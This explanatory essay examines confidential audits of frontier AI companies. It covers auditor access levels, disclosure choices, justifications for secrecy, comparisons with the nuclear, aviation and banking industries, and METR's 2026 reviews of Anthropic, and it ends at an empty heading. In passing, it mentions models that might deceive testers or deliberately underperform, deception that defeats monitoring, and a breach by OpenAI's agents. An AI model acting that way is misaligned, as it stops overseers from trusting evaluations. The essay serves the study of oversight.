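# Confidential Audits of AI Systems and Public Disclosure: Auditor Independence and Accountability Theatre

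## What is a third-party audit of an AI system, and who sees the results?

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company behind it, by an organisation that neither built the system nor uses it. The auditor compares what it finds with a stated claim or standard and reports the result. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, opened internal records to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the company's view that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says those models may have crossed an early-warning threshold. The public cannot fully see the reasons for this conclusion because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public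 material from METR's text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster.

The arrangement was not hidden. METR kept the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and that there are grounds for it, but they have to take many of those grounds on trust. Defenders see this as ordinary professional assurance, since companies show financial auditors and prospective buyers much that they would never publish. Sceptics say readers are only trusting an examiner the company let in instead of the company itself. Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "audit" and "confidential".

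### Audits and their neighbours

The standard vocabulary for audits comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft revision of ISO's auditing standard, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor starts from criteria (a law, a policy, a contractual promise), gathers verifiable evidence, and compares it with the criteria to produce findings. For an AI company, the evidence may be models, logs, internal data, documents or interviews. The criteria are often the weak point because the field has agreed on few of them.

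Auditors classify audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself, using its own staff or consultants acting for it. In a second-party audit, somebody with an interest in the company examines it, typically a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation examines the company. ANSI, the American standards institute, includes both regulators and private certifiers in this category.

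This scheme is harder to apply when a company hires an outside examiner. In 2018, Facebook hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, classify that case as a third-party audit, but they warn that usage varies and that a paid consultant may not count as "external" oversight. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses a stricter definition, in which a contractor of the developer is a second party and only an organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer is a third party.

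The strict definition has some merit, since a contract gives the company leverage over the auditor. But it would disqualify almost everyone who has seen the inside of a company building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), because such companies rarely open their records without at least a confidentiality agreement. The looser usage is more practical. It defines a third party as one that neither built nor uses the system. Whether the auditor's fee or contract compromises it is a separate question, about independence.

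An evaluation is narrower than an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. An audit may use both to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that a standard is met. METR (2026) was evaluating Claude Mythos 5.1 when it ran a few tests over ten business days, alongside a questionnaire, an interview and the company's own benchmark scores. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an external audit to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

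A successful audit can lead to certification. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, independent organisations called notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems, such as biometric ones, before the provider may market them with a CE label. A certificate shows that a system passed, but not how narrowly.

A regulator's inspection differs mainly in where its authority comes from. The inspector acts under public powers. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections tend to start from a complaint or a risk rule, because agencies lack the staff to visit everyone. In practice, public and private forms mix. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into three steps (designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence) and compares nine American industries. In aviation, public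 bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

### What access lets an auditor find

The usual vocabulary for access to AI systems comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which borrowed black-, grey- and white-box access from software testing and added its own category, outside-the-box access.

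An auditor with black-box access can enter inputs and read outputs. One bad answer is enough to prove that a failure exists, but proving that failures are absent is harder. Suppose 3,000 independent test prompts produce no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls below 5 per cent only when *p* exceeds roughly 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. The result is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in a thousand, which would mean ten thousand failures a day on a service answering ten million prompts a day. This bound holds only for prompts drawn from the same pool as the tests. A developer who knows the tests can also patch the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

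White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the values it computes as it works) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. The auditor can use the gradients to search for an input that breaks the system instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on a few harmful examples to see whether they bring back an ability that the developer had suppressed.

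Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box tester can only look for pandering in the model's answers, while a white-box tester can check whether anything in the model's internal state distinguishes users who say they are conservative from users who say they are liberal. Finding no such difference is much better evidence that the model will treat them the same, though the tools for reading internal states are still imperfect. Grey-box access gives auditors a partial view, such as the probabilities behind each output. With "de facto" white-box access, auditors can run any analysis they like on the company's servers but cannot copy the weights.

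None of this shows an auditor how the company behaves. To learn that, the auditor needs outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material in them that others had overlooked. Documents also show whether the developer knew of a problem and what it did next. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, decision logs and staff interviews, and some practitioners would put the interviews first. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor handed a million documents is as stuck as one handed nothing: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." This need explains the interest in embedded evaluators,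 outsiders who work within a company with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this arrangement as "employee-like access".

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, in which auditors can only query the system, as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that this access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and gives results that are faithful to how the system behaves in use. The paper disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest, because the minimum access can still be too little to support a particular claim. Queries are enough to check that a model refuses a given list of requests, but they can't show that the company has no more dangerous model in internal use.

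Brundage and colleagues turn the point into a ladder of four assurance levels, with cost guesses that they call very uncertain:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can catch | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited ($300,000–600,000) | Weeks to a few months of querying, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment |
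| 2. Moderate ($1 million or more) | Months; internal documents, partial view of internals, interviews across departments | Cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High (several million a year) | Years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high (several million a year) | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques |

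In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. So for now, an auditor who reports finding nothing is assuming some honesty on the company's part.

### Five things to publish or withhold

An audit is confidential if the company or the auditor withholds any of the audit's evidence, findings or terms from the public. The term covers so many arrangements that readers learn little from it alone. An audit has five separate things to disclose.

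A company may be able to keep the existence of an audit secret. Brundage and colleagues note that even the evaluator's identity sometimes stays secret, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions a "silent exit option" for the companies that took part in its pilot. If companies can commission audits without disclosing them, the audits the public hears about are a selected sample.

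An audit's contract sets its terms: scope, access, payment, and who may review, cut or publish the findings. These terms affect how readers should interpret the findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review outright and that it redacted nothing. Without both disclosures, a reader could not tell whether Anthropic had cut anything.

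Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit result without knowing what access the auditor had and what methods it used. But there is a decent case for withholding some details of the methods, even from the developer, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model on them. In biosecurity, the answers to those questions may also be dangerous to share.

Findings are the auditor's conclusions, favourable or not. In May, METR (2026) published the unfavourable finding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Evidence, the last of the five, would let an outsider redo the reasoning, and companies guard it most closely.

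### Who receives what

The results of an audit may go to the company's management, its board, a regulator, an insurer or business customer, or the public. Managers can fix the fault, and the board can overrule managers who don't want to. Regulators can compel action where the law allows. Insurers can charge more, and both insurers and customers can refuse to do business with the company. If the results are public, researchers and journalists might notice the auditor's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend sending the full report to the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators, and giving outsiders a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

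Take an invented company, Tallis, which claims that its model will not help anyone write malware. An invented auditor spends two months on the claim. The safeguards hold in English but fail in 14 of 400 attempts in other languages, so the auditor concludes that the claim is false as stated. Tallis and the auditor have agreed on the following distribution:

| | Management | Board | Regulator | Insurer or customer | Public |
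|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it took place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terms | Full | Full | Full | Summary | None |
| Methods | Most | Most | Full | Summary | Summary |
| Findings | Full | Full | Full | Full | Redacted |
| Evidence | Most | None | On request | None | None |

Tallis could truthfully call this audit public, though a critic could just as truthfully call it secret. Small changes to what is published matter a good deal. If Tallis redacts the sentence about other languages, the public reads only that the safeguards held in English, which is true but badly misleading. If the terms are published too, readers at least learn that Tallis had the power to make cuts.

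The public column alone allows 17 combinations, even before anyone redacts individual sentences. Disclosing any of the other four items reveals that the audit happened, so there are 16 patterns in which the public knows about the audit, plus complete silence. More publicity does not always mean more oversight. If Tallis published nothing, but the regulator held the full findings and could block the model's release, the audit might constrain Tallis more than a public summary that no one had the power to act on.

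### Four tests of credible oversight

An audit works if a real problem in the system can reach someone who will act on it. For that to happen, the auditor must be able to find the problem and be free to report it, someone with the power to act must be able to believe the report, and the report must have consequences.

Finding the problem depends on the auditor's access, time and skill. If Tallis's auditor had tested only in English, it would have passed the model in good faith.

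An auditor's freedom to report its findings depends partly on the company's veto and redaction rights under the contract, and partly on pressures outside the contract. An unpaid evaluator may still hope to be invited back, which is known as access dependence. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested in its pilot.

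Someone who can change what the company does has to believe the audit. A regulator who has read the evidence can judge it directly, but an outsider with only a two-page summary has to judge the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest instead.

Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another. If a problem had an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the four stages it reached, it would have only about a 41 per cent chance of reaching a remedy (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

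Consequences are the easiest of the four to forget, because an audit feels finished when the report arrives. Raji and colleagues point out that a company can ignore the results or keep them behind a nondisclosure agreement. Stein and colleagues advise AI developers to commit, before the audit begins, to which actions they will take in response to which results. In Tallis's case, that would have meant deciding in advance how many failures in 400 would block the model's release.

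## Why do companies want audit evidence kept confidential?

Companies give five main reasons for keeping audit material private: publication could help rivals, help attackers, expose customers, invite lawsuits, or make staff less frank with the auditor. All five have some merit, but they justify withholding different things for different lengths of time. For example, a good reason to withhold a training log often doesn't justify withholding the conclusion the auditor drew from it.

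### Trade secrets

Copying a training technique costs a rival far less than discovering one. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators would carry proprietary information to competitors. The worry is reasonable, since thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, by Brundage and colleagues' count. Even an auditor who can only send queries may learn more than the company intends. People have used queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train cheaper imitations on its answers (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). Paying customers can do the same with a released model, so the risk from an auditor's queries matters mostly for unreleased ones.

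Trade secrecy covers much of an audit's evidence and some of its methods, but seldom its findings. For example, the safeguards of Tallis, the invented company, failed in 14 of 400 attempts in languages other than English. Publishing that number would not teach a rival how to train a better model. Some findings are exceptions, such as how much AI speeds up a company's own research. The protection should also expire. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier only while it is within about a year of the best, which suggests that many technical secrets lose much of their value in about a year. Redactions made to protect those secrets could lapse then.

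The hard cases are those where a commercial secret is also a safety hazard, such as a training method that makes a model both cheaper to run and harder to monitor. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Companies stretch the case for confidentiality furthest when they apply it to everything non-public. Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from an outside review of a breach by its agents, and "non-public" covers much that no competitor would pay for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts information more finely, into structural, procedural, operational and technical. Technical material carries the highest security risk. Structural information would only modestly embarrass the company if it got out, and an auditor can't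 plan the audit properly without it.

### Information that would help attackers

If Tallis's auditor published the 14 prompts that worked, anyone could reuse them. This is a reason to keep evidence and methods confidential, and occasionally the details of a finding, such as which language or kind of malware it involved.

How long audit evidence should stay confidential depends on whether the company can fix the problem. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give the vendor about 90 days before they publish, and a similar delay would suit a broken safeguard. Instructions for making a pathogen, however, remain dangerous after 90 days. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold details of how they think someone might use AI to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and few critics object. Model weights also need long protection, because a thief can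 run a stolen model without the company's safeguards.

The risk of helping attackers does not justify hiding the fact that a safeguard fails. Determined attackers will probably find the failure themselves, while customers who haven't been told about it will keep relying on the safeguard. An open-ended promise to publish "once fixed" also gives a company a reason never to declare the fix complete. It is better to set a publication deadline that runs from the day the auditor reports.

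### Customers' data

People type medical histories, legal troubles and their employers' source code into chatbots. An auditor investigating real harm may need to read some of these conversations. Privacy law and export controls can restrict what the auditor sees as well as what is published. Export controls, for example, may bar foreign nationals from some technical information.

Privacy is a reason to withhold raw evidence for as long as anyone could identify the people in it, which may be their whole lives. It hardly applies to the other four items. A company can publish how many conversations showed a given failure without publishing the conversations, unless the number is small enough to identify someone.

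### Legal liability

A written finding that a safeguard fails is useful to anyone who later sues, because it shows what the company knew and when. AI companies already face what Goyal and colleagues call a wave of litigation over chatbot-related harms. A worried legal department would want to withhold the findings, the evidence and every draft until the last possible claim had expired, which could take many years.

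From the public's side, this is the weakest of the five reasons, since confidentiality withholds evidence from people the product injured, among others. There is still a decent argument for it. If a company that looked for a fault faces worse liability than one that never looked, companies will look less, by commissioning narrower audits or asking for oral reports.

Secrecy is a poor remedy for that problem, partly because a confidentiality contract usually can't defeat a court order. Brundage and colleagues favour narrow "safe harbours", which legally protect people who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practice, but they insist that these must not free both developer and auditor from responsibility for the same harm. They mainly want to protect auditors, who have far less money than the companies they audit and might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued over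 an unwelcome finding. They are much warier of protecting developers, and warn against granting them broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit. They also point out that a sound audit can help in court by showing that a company, or a business that relied on its model, took reasonable care. A company that wants to use its favourable audits in court and keep unfavourable ones secret is asking for more than protection from unfair suits.

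### Candour

The last argument for confidentiality is that people tell an auditor more when their words won't be published. An engineer may admit privately that the team skipped a test but never say so on the record. This argument justifies withholding interview notes and interviewees' names, perhaps for as long as those people work in the industry, but not the contract or any finding the auditor can state without revealing its source.

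An engineer who fears losing their job, however, is mostly afraid of their employer, so secrecy towards the public does little to protect them if the company reviews the draft. Reuters describes a proposal to have lab employees observe embedded evaluators as they work, which would protect trade secrets but make staff less candid. Another proposal would bar evaluators from working at two labs at once, which would stop an auditor from comparing companies side by side.

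### The case for seeing everything and publishing less

Brundage and colleagues argue that the public, as well as companies, has a reason to accept some confidentiality. Whether a safety claim is true often depends on details that a company has good reason to withhold and that most readers could not interpret. The public also can't rely on the company's word alone, because the company profits from releasing the product. So an independent expert has to see the private material and publish a conclusion that other people can trust.

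They expect this private material to matter more over time. Companies may run their most dangerous systems only internally, or sell versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, and outsiders can't test either. Misuse will push companies to publish less about weaknesses. When a system is made of many interacting models, little can be learned from its final answers. A sufficiently capable model might also deceive its testers or deliberately do badly on a test.

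An outsider can also assess a product correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. The company may change a filter the week after the test. Components that are safe on their own may be dangerous when combined, or a company with a well-protected public service may secure its stored weights poorly. Publishing more detail about the chatbot would not reveal any of these problems.

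The four assurance levels described above can be read as a list of what the auditor no longer has to take on trust.

At the first level, the auditor queries several versions of one system, reads its written-out reasoning and switches its safety filters on and off. The auditor accepts the company's written statements on most other matters. In the paper's suitably modest sample conclusion, a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

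The second level adds samples of training and test logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and the unredacted safety case (the company's structured argument that the system is safe). The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model under examination is the one customers get. The third level extends white-box access to every model, and the auditor also gets the training data and reads internal messages about safety as they are written. An oversight body also receives the unredacted reports. The fourth level borrows from arms control and assumes that the company may be cheating, so several independent teams even test samples of hardware for interference.

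Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Each higher level gives the auditor access to more secrets, so it needs stronger protection. They suggest working on company premises or on monitored devices, dividing the most sensitive material among different auditors, and using "clean teams". This practice comes from company mergers, where the people who see a target's secrets stay out of decisions in which they could exploit them. The company should not be able to watch the tests, and an auditor who is refused access without justification should assume the worst about the withheld material.

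How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying how far the auditor could see into the model, how many queries the auditor could make and how large an analysis tool the auditor could train. More queries and computing helped more than deeper access when the auditor was estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. In the third audit, which tested for lies by four large language models, gaining access to a first hidden layer made the crucial difference, but more access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the tool's training. The first two experiments used small classifiers built for the purpose, so the trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. Companies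 and auditors can still use the pattern when they negotiate access. A company has a fair case for withholding internals from a fairness auditor if it offers plenty of queries instead, but that case is weak when the auditor suspects manipulation.

The argument for giving auditors deep access is strong, but it does less to settle how much the public should be told afterwards. Outsiders who get only a summary have to trust the auditor, which is why the same paper also recommends strict safeguards on independence. The argument also doesn't show that private audits work better than public ones, and defenders of confidentiality usually cite older industries to support that claim.

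### Nuclear plants: private reviews with powerful readers

The best example for the defence is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect other companies' plants, and keeps their reports from the public. The utilities that oversee INPO also gave it authority to press individual members for change, an arrangement that NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls unique. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.)

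Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits this harsh but private peer review and the involvement of chief executives for the nuclear industry's recovery. American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after the accident, and above 90 per cent in the three years before the article.

The change in running time is impressive, but it is weak evidence for secrecy. Running time measures reliability, which is related to safety but isn't the same thing. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same decades, and competition in electricity markets gave owners a new reason to avoid shutdowns. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and nobody has tried a version of INPO that published its reports. The people praising INPO in the article include a utility chairman and the head of an industry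 policy organisation.

The courts considered the candour argument directly. INPO had shared its reports with the NRC since 1982, as Judge Edwards recounted in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. In 1984 the NRC refused to give copies to a campaign group, Critical Mass, which sued under the Freedom of Information Act. A trial judge sided with the NRC, reasoning that disclosure would create antagonism and damage the agency's effectiveness, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1991), but an appeal panel reversed that decision. In 1992 the full appeals court ruled that the reports could stay secret. The summary in ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) says the reports drew on candid comments from plant employees. The court's rule protected any commercial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and does not customarily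 publish, so it did not require proof that disclosure would make employees less candid. The judges therefore found the secrecy lawful without establishing that it made plants safer.

INPO undoubtedly has powerful readers. Its ratings reach chief executives and insurers, and the regulator can read its reports. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance, and that federal law in effect makes the plants insure one another, so each owner has a financial stake in the others' conduct. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought the oil industry should have a similar body. The key point, according to Morse's summary in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, is that self-policing should supplement government regulation.

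### Aviation: secret names, public lessons

Confidential incident reporting in American aviation keeps much less secret than the comparison with AI audits suggests. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power over their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports and puts many of them in a public database.

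People use the system heavily, which is decent evidence that protection from punishment encourages them to share information. It is harder to tell how many accidents the reports have prevented, because much else in aviation changed too. Brundage and colleagues attribute the industry's safety record to several overlapping protections, including approval of designs before use, mandatory incident reporting and, in some cases, criminal liability. They also conclude that safety reporting needs structural independence and protection from retaliation. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they blame partly on excessive self-certification, happened in an industry that already had confidential reporting.

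An AI company could copy the aviation bargain by letting the auditor publish what staff revealed without naming them. But while thousands of pilots might have made a given error on approach, perhaps six people know why a company cut short a particular safety test, so their managers could guess which of them talked.

### Banks: a secret grade nobody outside can check

American bank examiners grade each bank on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). Typically only the bank's main regulator and senior management know the grade, according to American Banker's *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think*. Examination reports belong to the regulator, even when they are in the bank's own files, and guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2019) warns that unauthorised disclosure may bring criminal penalties.

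Bank regulators also keep CAMELS ratings from insurers. When some insurers began asking banks for their ratings before selling liability cover for directors and officers, the regulators issued a joint advisory, OCC (2005), reminding banks that disclosure was prohibited. They also asked state insurance commissioners to help stop the practice. The nuclear industry lets insurers use its secret grades, so it is hard to treat either industry's rules as proof that there is one natural way to keep such grades secret.

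Bank regulators keep examination grades confidential mainly because they fear a bad grade would frighten depositors into a run, according to American Banker. Candour matters less, because a bank can't decline to be examined. An AI company has no depositors to start a run, so this argument applies poorly to AI audits.

Outsiders have almost no way to test whether the secrecy works. In the debate over bank stress tests, Karen Shaw Petrou, who runs the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, told American Banker that she was "profoundly unpersuaded" that secrecy had stabilised anything. She thought more openness would have let the market find the problems earlier. Her firm's paper *Make Camels Ratings Public Already* suggests that banks' ratings lag behind trouble, but it can't confirm this because the ratings are confidential. As early as 1966, in a passage quoted by the law firm Davis Polk,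 the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis complained of "secret evidence, secret law, and secret policy". The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, also objects, saying that secrecy hides how far examiners have drifted into immaterial matters. The institute has an interest in lighter examination, but its objection is still telling because the secrecy is supposed to protect banks.

### When nobody with power reads the audit

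In nuclear power, banking and aviation, someone outside the examined company receives the private information and can act on it. The NRC can shut down a reactor, bank regulators can restrict or close a bank, and aviation's reporting system operates alongside an agency that can ground aircraft. These industries therefore offer little evidence about a confidential AI audit that goes only to the managers who commissioned it.

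To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Tallis has a serious fault. The auditor finds it 80 per cent of the time if interviews are confidential, but only 50 per cent of the time if the auditor will publish everything, because staff are guarded. Suppose also that a public finding leads to a fix in 60 per cent of cases.

| Arrangement | Auditor finds the fault | Finding leads to a fix | Fault fixed |
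|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Secret, only management reads it | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Secret, a regulator can block release | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Interviews secret, findings public | 80% | 60% | 48% |

With these figures, a secret audit must lead to a fix at least 37.5 per cent of the time to match a fully public one. A powerful reader might easily achieve that. Conscientious management might too, but the public would then be relying on management's conscience, which the audit was meant to make unnecessary. The last row assumes that staff care only about keeping their names and exact words private. If they would also keep quiet to avoid an embarrassing finding, that option's advantage shrinks.

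The US government already reviews AI models in secret and can act on the results. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House declined to publish the framework it discussed with AI companies for evaluating their models. Yet in June the government had used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company strengthened their security. Outsiders can't judge whether officials asked for the right changes, much as they can't judge a CAMELS grade, but they can see that the review had consequences. The outside review of OpenAI's breach had no such government backing. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law, which requires frontier developers to report only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

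## What could outside evaluators see and publish at Anthropic and OpenAI?

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in outside evaluators with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same. By mid-November METR had spent eleven weeks studying the pace of Anthropic's research and had published two reports. OpenAI had signed up four assessors for a pilot and announced some of the terms. Ranking the two arrangements directly would be premature, because OpenAI's, unlike Anthropic's, has to be judged mostly by its terms rather than its results.

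### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the investigation took about 28 person-weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no fee, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models), which it used mostly to analyse data. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

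Fifteen interviews is few for a large company, but the data was unusually rich. METR saw measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power spent in each area, test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of its report quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Few employees have unrestricted access to everything either, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's phrase "employee-like access", but it does suggest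 that the phrase has no fixed meaning, which matters for the comparison with OpenAI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

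The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the statistical noise within one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does. The first explanation would weaken the finding, but the second would leave it mostly intact.

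Outsiders can collect test results for released models. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at those models could conclude that progress was steady except for one jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, but that the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, METR's access to data that outsiders can't collect changed the conclusion as well as making it more precise.

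METR also guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Readers have to take this last finding largely on trust because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

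Some indirect evidence suggests that METR followed the data. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who report something they did not expect are less likely to be reporting their own assumptions. But the evidence moved METR towards what Anthropic had already been saying in public. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a finding that its research has doubled in speed may please investors but alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious which way an evaluator trying to please the company would have leaned.

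### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's companion review compared what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic said in a risk report published in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR read a private version of that report.

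*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version reads "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

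The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2, and a reader could not tell which it was. Leaving out the doubt matters at least as much as leaving out the number, because "not yet" reads as a settled judgement, while the private text describes a close call. No one had to lie, and a reviewer who had seen only the public version could not have caught these omissions.

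The two "factors of two" measure different things. METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's progress now with its progress in an earlier period, while Anthropic's statement compares research done with AI's help to the same research without it. We can use METR's guesses to make a rough conversion. Call the earlier pace 1 and the current pace 2. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, it adds 0.8, so without AI the pace would be 1.2, and AI multiplies progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Replacing the current pace with METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 gives about 1.2 and 2.1. These calculations treat gains in test scores as a measure of research speed. They also assume that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period, which is surely false, so the true multiples are probably somewhat higher. Still, they suggest that METR's doubling and Anthropic's "not yet" can both be true, and that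 a headline saying METR had caught the company in a false statement would go too far.

METR said only that it was plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. She thought, from her own reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". People at the same organisation, working from overlapping evidence, can therefore differ in how strong a conclusion they draw.

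Because an outsider read both versions, the public now knows that Anthropic was less sure in private, roughly how close its central estimate came to two, and that a competent reader thinks Anthropic may have already passed the warning threshold. The public can't check how METR got from the private figures to 1.97, or whether Anthropic's other indicators agreed. Those indicators matter because readers would interpret a 1.97 differently if four others stood at 1.5 than if they stood at 2.3.

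An earlier METR review used the same kind of reading to find simpler mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small sample. METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text, so readers could see what the criticism had led Anthropic to change. No comparable record exists yet for the November review.

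### What the redactions took away

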